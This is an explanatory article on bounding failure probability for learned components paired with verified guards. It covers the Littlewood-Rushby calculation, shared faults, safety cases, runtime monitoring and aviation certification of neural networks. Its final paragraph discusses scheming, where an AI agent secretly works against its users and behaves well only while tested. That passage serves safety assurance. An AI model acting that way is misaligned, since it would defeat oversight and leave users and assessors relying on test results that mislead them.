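A learned component with a guard has the same structure, since the guard blocks or replaces unsafe actions. If the driving network fails on 3 in 10,000 demands and the guard has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the chance of failure per demand is at most

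3/10,000 × 1/100 = 3 in a million.

To reach this figure by testing alone, the company would need about a million failure-free trials instead of 10,000.

The guard is either perfect or it isn't, so failures don't accumulate as independent risks would. An independent 3-in-a-million risk on each demand would give a 95% chance of at least one failure in a million demands. Here that chance is at most 1%, because a perfect guard never fails. If an attacker can make the network fail at will, pA is 1 and the bound rises to 1 in 100. Provided that "perfect" covers everything an attacker can do, this means there is a 99% chance that no attack will ever succeed, not that one attack in 100 will.

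The result covers only failures to act. Littlewood and Rushby treat needless actions separately, because either channel can trigger the safety response and the other can't prevent it. A guard that brakes hard when the road ahead is clear may cause a rear-end crash. The designer therefore also needs evidence about how often the guard acts when it shouldn't.

### Where the 1 in 100 comes from

Testers can estimate pA by counting failures, but they can't count how often one particular guard is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby suggest imagining all the programs that similar teams might have written for the same task using the same methods. The probability that the guard is imperfect is then the share of these programs with at least one dangerous fault. In practice, assessors have to judge this probability from the quality of the specification, the extent of the proof and the absence of failures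 in tests.

They consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, and chose 1 in 100 for their example to be cautious. But they admit that there was "no experience in assessing probabilities of imperfection". A proof doesn't make the probability zero, because the specification, the model or the trusted base may be wrong. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, which is a reason not to assume a very small probability, although those systems were much more complicated than a braking guard. If testers find a dangerous fault in the guard, it can no longer be considered perfect and has to be replaced.

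The 3 in 10,000 is uncertain too, because it is an upper bound with 95% confidence. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* gives a rule for this from later work by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo, which is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% sure that pA is below 3 in 10,000 and 90% sure that pB is below 1 in 100, they can be at least 85% sure that the chance of failure is below 3 in a million. The rule doesn't limit how high the chance of failure could be in the other 15% of cases.

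### Doubts that go together

An assessor who wants a single probability of failure has to average over everything pA and pB might be, and the two may be related. If the network keeps failing in tests, for instance, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the task, and so trust their guard less as well. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, stress that the multiplication rule does not remove this kind of dependence. In each row below, the average of pA is 3 in 10,000 and the average of pB is 1 in 100:

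| What the assessor believes | Average of pA × pB |
|---|---|
| The two numbers are unrelated | 3 in a million |
| The developers are equally likely to be careful (pA = 1 in 10,000, pB = 0.2%) or careless (pA = 5 in 10,000, pB = 1.8%) | 4.6 in a million |
| There is a 99% chance that neither channel ever fails, and a 1% chance that pA is 3% and the guard is certainly imperfect | 300 in a million |

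In the last row, the guard adds nothing to the estimate from the tests, because it is imperfect in exactly the case where the network fails.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only good reason for such a link is a fault that both channels might share. They propose a separate probability, C, for shared faults, and assume that if there is one, both channels always fail. The chance of failure per demand is then at most about

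C + pA × pB.

British guidance for nuclear power recommends never claiming a probability below 1 in 100,000 for shared faults. With this value for C, the guarded car's bound rises from 3 to 13 in a million. Making the guard a hundred times less likely to be imperfect would reduce the bound only to about 10 in a million. Beyond a certain point, looking for shared faults is therefore better than improving the proof.

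A wrong specification is the most obvious shared fault. Suppose the developers define an obstacle as anything that rises above the road, train the network to avoid such objects, and prove that the guard stops for them. A deep trench across the road isn't an obstacle under this definition, so the car may drive into it even though the network passed every test and the proof is correct.

Something similar happened in February 2005 to an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London. Two of its engines stopped because their tanks were empty, though there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one judged "healthiest" was meant to send the commands. Both had known faults, and the chosen one produced the correct commands but could not transmit them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system suppressed its alarms unless both computers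 had failed. The pumps and the warning both failed because they relied on the same mistaken judgment that a computer was healthy. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

### Putting the numbers into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the usual form, in which arguments connect each claim to smaller claims or to evidence. For the guarded car, the main claim might be that it fails to stop for an obstacle on at most 13 in a million demands. It rests on three smaller claims:

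| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The network fails on at most 3 in 10,000 demands | 10,000 failure-free trials | New roads, retraining or an attacker |
| The guard has at most a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect | A machine-checked proof, reviews and tests | A bug in the trusted base, or brakes weaker than in the model |
| The chance of a shared fault is at most 1 in 100,000 | Separate sensors and a search for common causes | A wrong definition of an obstacle |

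The right-hand column matters as much as the numbers. The proof takes up only part of one row, and a reader can see what other evidence the main claim needs.

### Monitoring the assumptions

A system can check some of the entries in that column while it runs. Littlewood and Rushby recommend monitoring the claims and assumptions of the safety case. Monitoring the detailed requirements of each component is less useful, because critical software usually meets them and the mistake is often in the requirements. On the A340, a monitor could have checked how the fuel was distributed between the tanks. Engineers can write such a condition in a formal language and use software to generate a monitor that provably raises an alarm as soon as the condition is false.

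A monitor can strengthen a guarantee by replacing one of its assumptions with a weaker one, contrary to Hatfield-Dodds's objection that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. The proof for the braking guard assumes that the road is never too slippery for the brakes to slow the car at 5 m/s². Suppose the car continually estimates the available grip, and the backup controller stops it whenever the estimate falls below 6 m/s². The proof then only has to assume that the estimates are right and that grip never falls from 6 to below 5 m/s² while the car is stopping, which takes about four seconds from 20 m/s.

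That helps when a road gradually gets wetter, but the objection still applies to assumptions that can fail without warning, as on a sudden patch of ice. It also applies to assumptions that no instrument can measure, such as the assumption that the specification expresses what people want. For both kinds, designers need a broader model or a more modest claim.

Monitoring also reveals mistakes in the safety case before anyone is hurt. If the case assumes that grip falls below the limit on one trip in 1,000, but this happens on 20 of the first 1,000, the assumption is wrong even if every car stopped in time. Lee and colleagues therefore want safety cases for AI systems to be connected to live measurements and revised as the measurements change.

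### What aviation regulators accept

Aviation authorities have long accepted software based on how people developed and checked it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why this is difficult for neural networks. Nobody can trace an individual weight back to a requirement, and the share of code that tests exercise, a standard measure of thoroughness, becomes meaningless because one test can exercise the whole network.

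Aviation authorities grade software from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will at first accept learned components only below levels A and B, and only if their training ends before use and relies on labelled examples. EASA does not lower the level just because a learned component is part of a larger system, so adding a guard does not automatically make a less trustworthy network acceptable. It also asks for measurable bounds on how well a network will perform on new data. EASA is exploring formal methods and monitoring as ways to meet its objectives, but Werner, Christensen and colleagues note in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and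 methods are sufficient.

These are not yet final rules. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the first proposal came out in November 2025 and covers systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, where the human user may be far away or absent.

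The industry's own standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late. In August 2025, after a first ballot that had produced about 1,800 comments, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting documents to follow in June 2027. The 2025 draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and don't change in use, and developers can't use it for anything above level C.

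The US Federal Aviation Administration has started with individual applications instead. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show that a small neural network meets the existing rules. The network recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, who make the decision, and its assurance level is only D. The evidence included a description of the network's operating conditions, training data and test results.

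### Safety cases for larger models

The National Academies judged in 2025 that verification methods were orders of magnitude behind the leading perception models. They considered it infeasible to scale existing methods enough to give meaningful guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Their assessment drew on the 2023 verification competition, and the tools have improved since. But the proofs in the 2026 competition still cover much smaller networks, and mostly concern small changes to their inputs. The Academies also thought that for many uses, other properties, such as coping with different weather, matter more than resistance to small changes.

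Safety cases for the largest models therefore depend mainly on tests and expert judgement. Lee and colleagues include formal methods as one of seven kinds of evidence, but explain why the traditional approach does not transfer easily. Developers discover what a model can do only after training it. Often there is no agreed right answer to compare its output with, so a safety case may claim only that the model is no worse than the people or software it replaces, and those may never have been certified. A supplier can also update a model without telling its customers, and any bound from earlier tests then applies to a model no longer in use.

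Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system. Now that AI can write convincing documents and companies are in a hurry to release models, a case may look coherent even though nobody understands it. They propose that whoever approves a system should have to explain its safety argument, predict what would happen if something changed, and say which parts they don't understand. They have devised tests of these abilities but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

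Barrett and colleagues worked through the example of a fictional robot company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. They considered the danger of scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its users. They report that the developers of leading models do not currently supply safety cases for the models themselves, though such a company would benefit from building one into its own safety case. Random tests can't replace a safety case for the model if the agent might behave well only during testing. In the two-channel calculation, a cautious company would have to set pA to 1, and its estimate would then depend entirely on the guard and on C.
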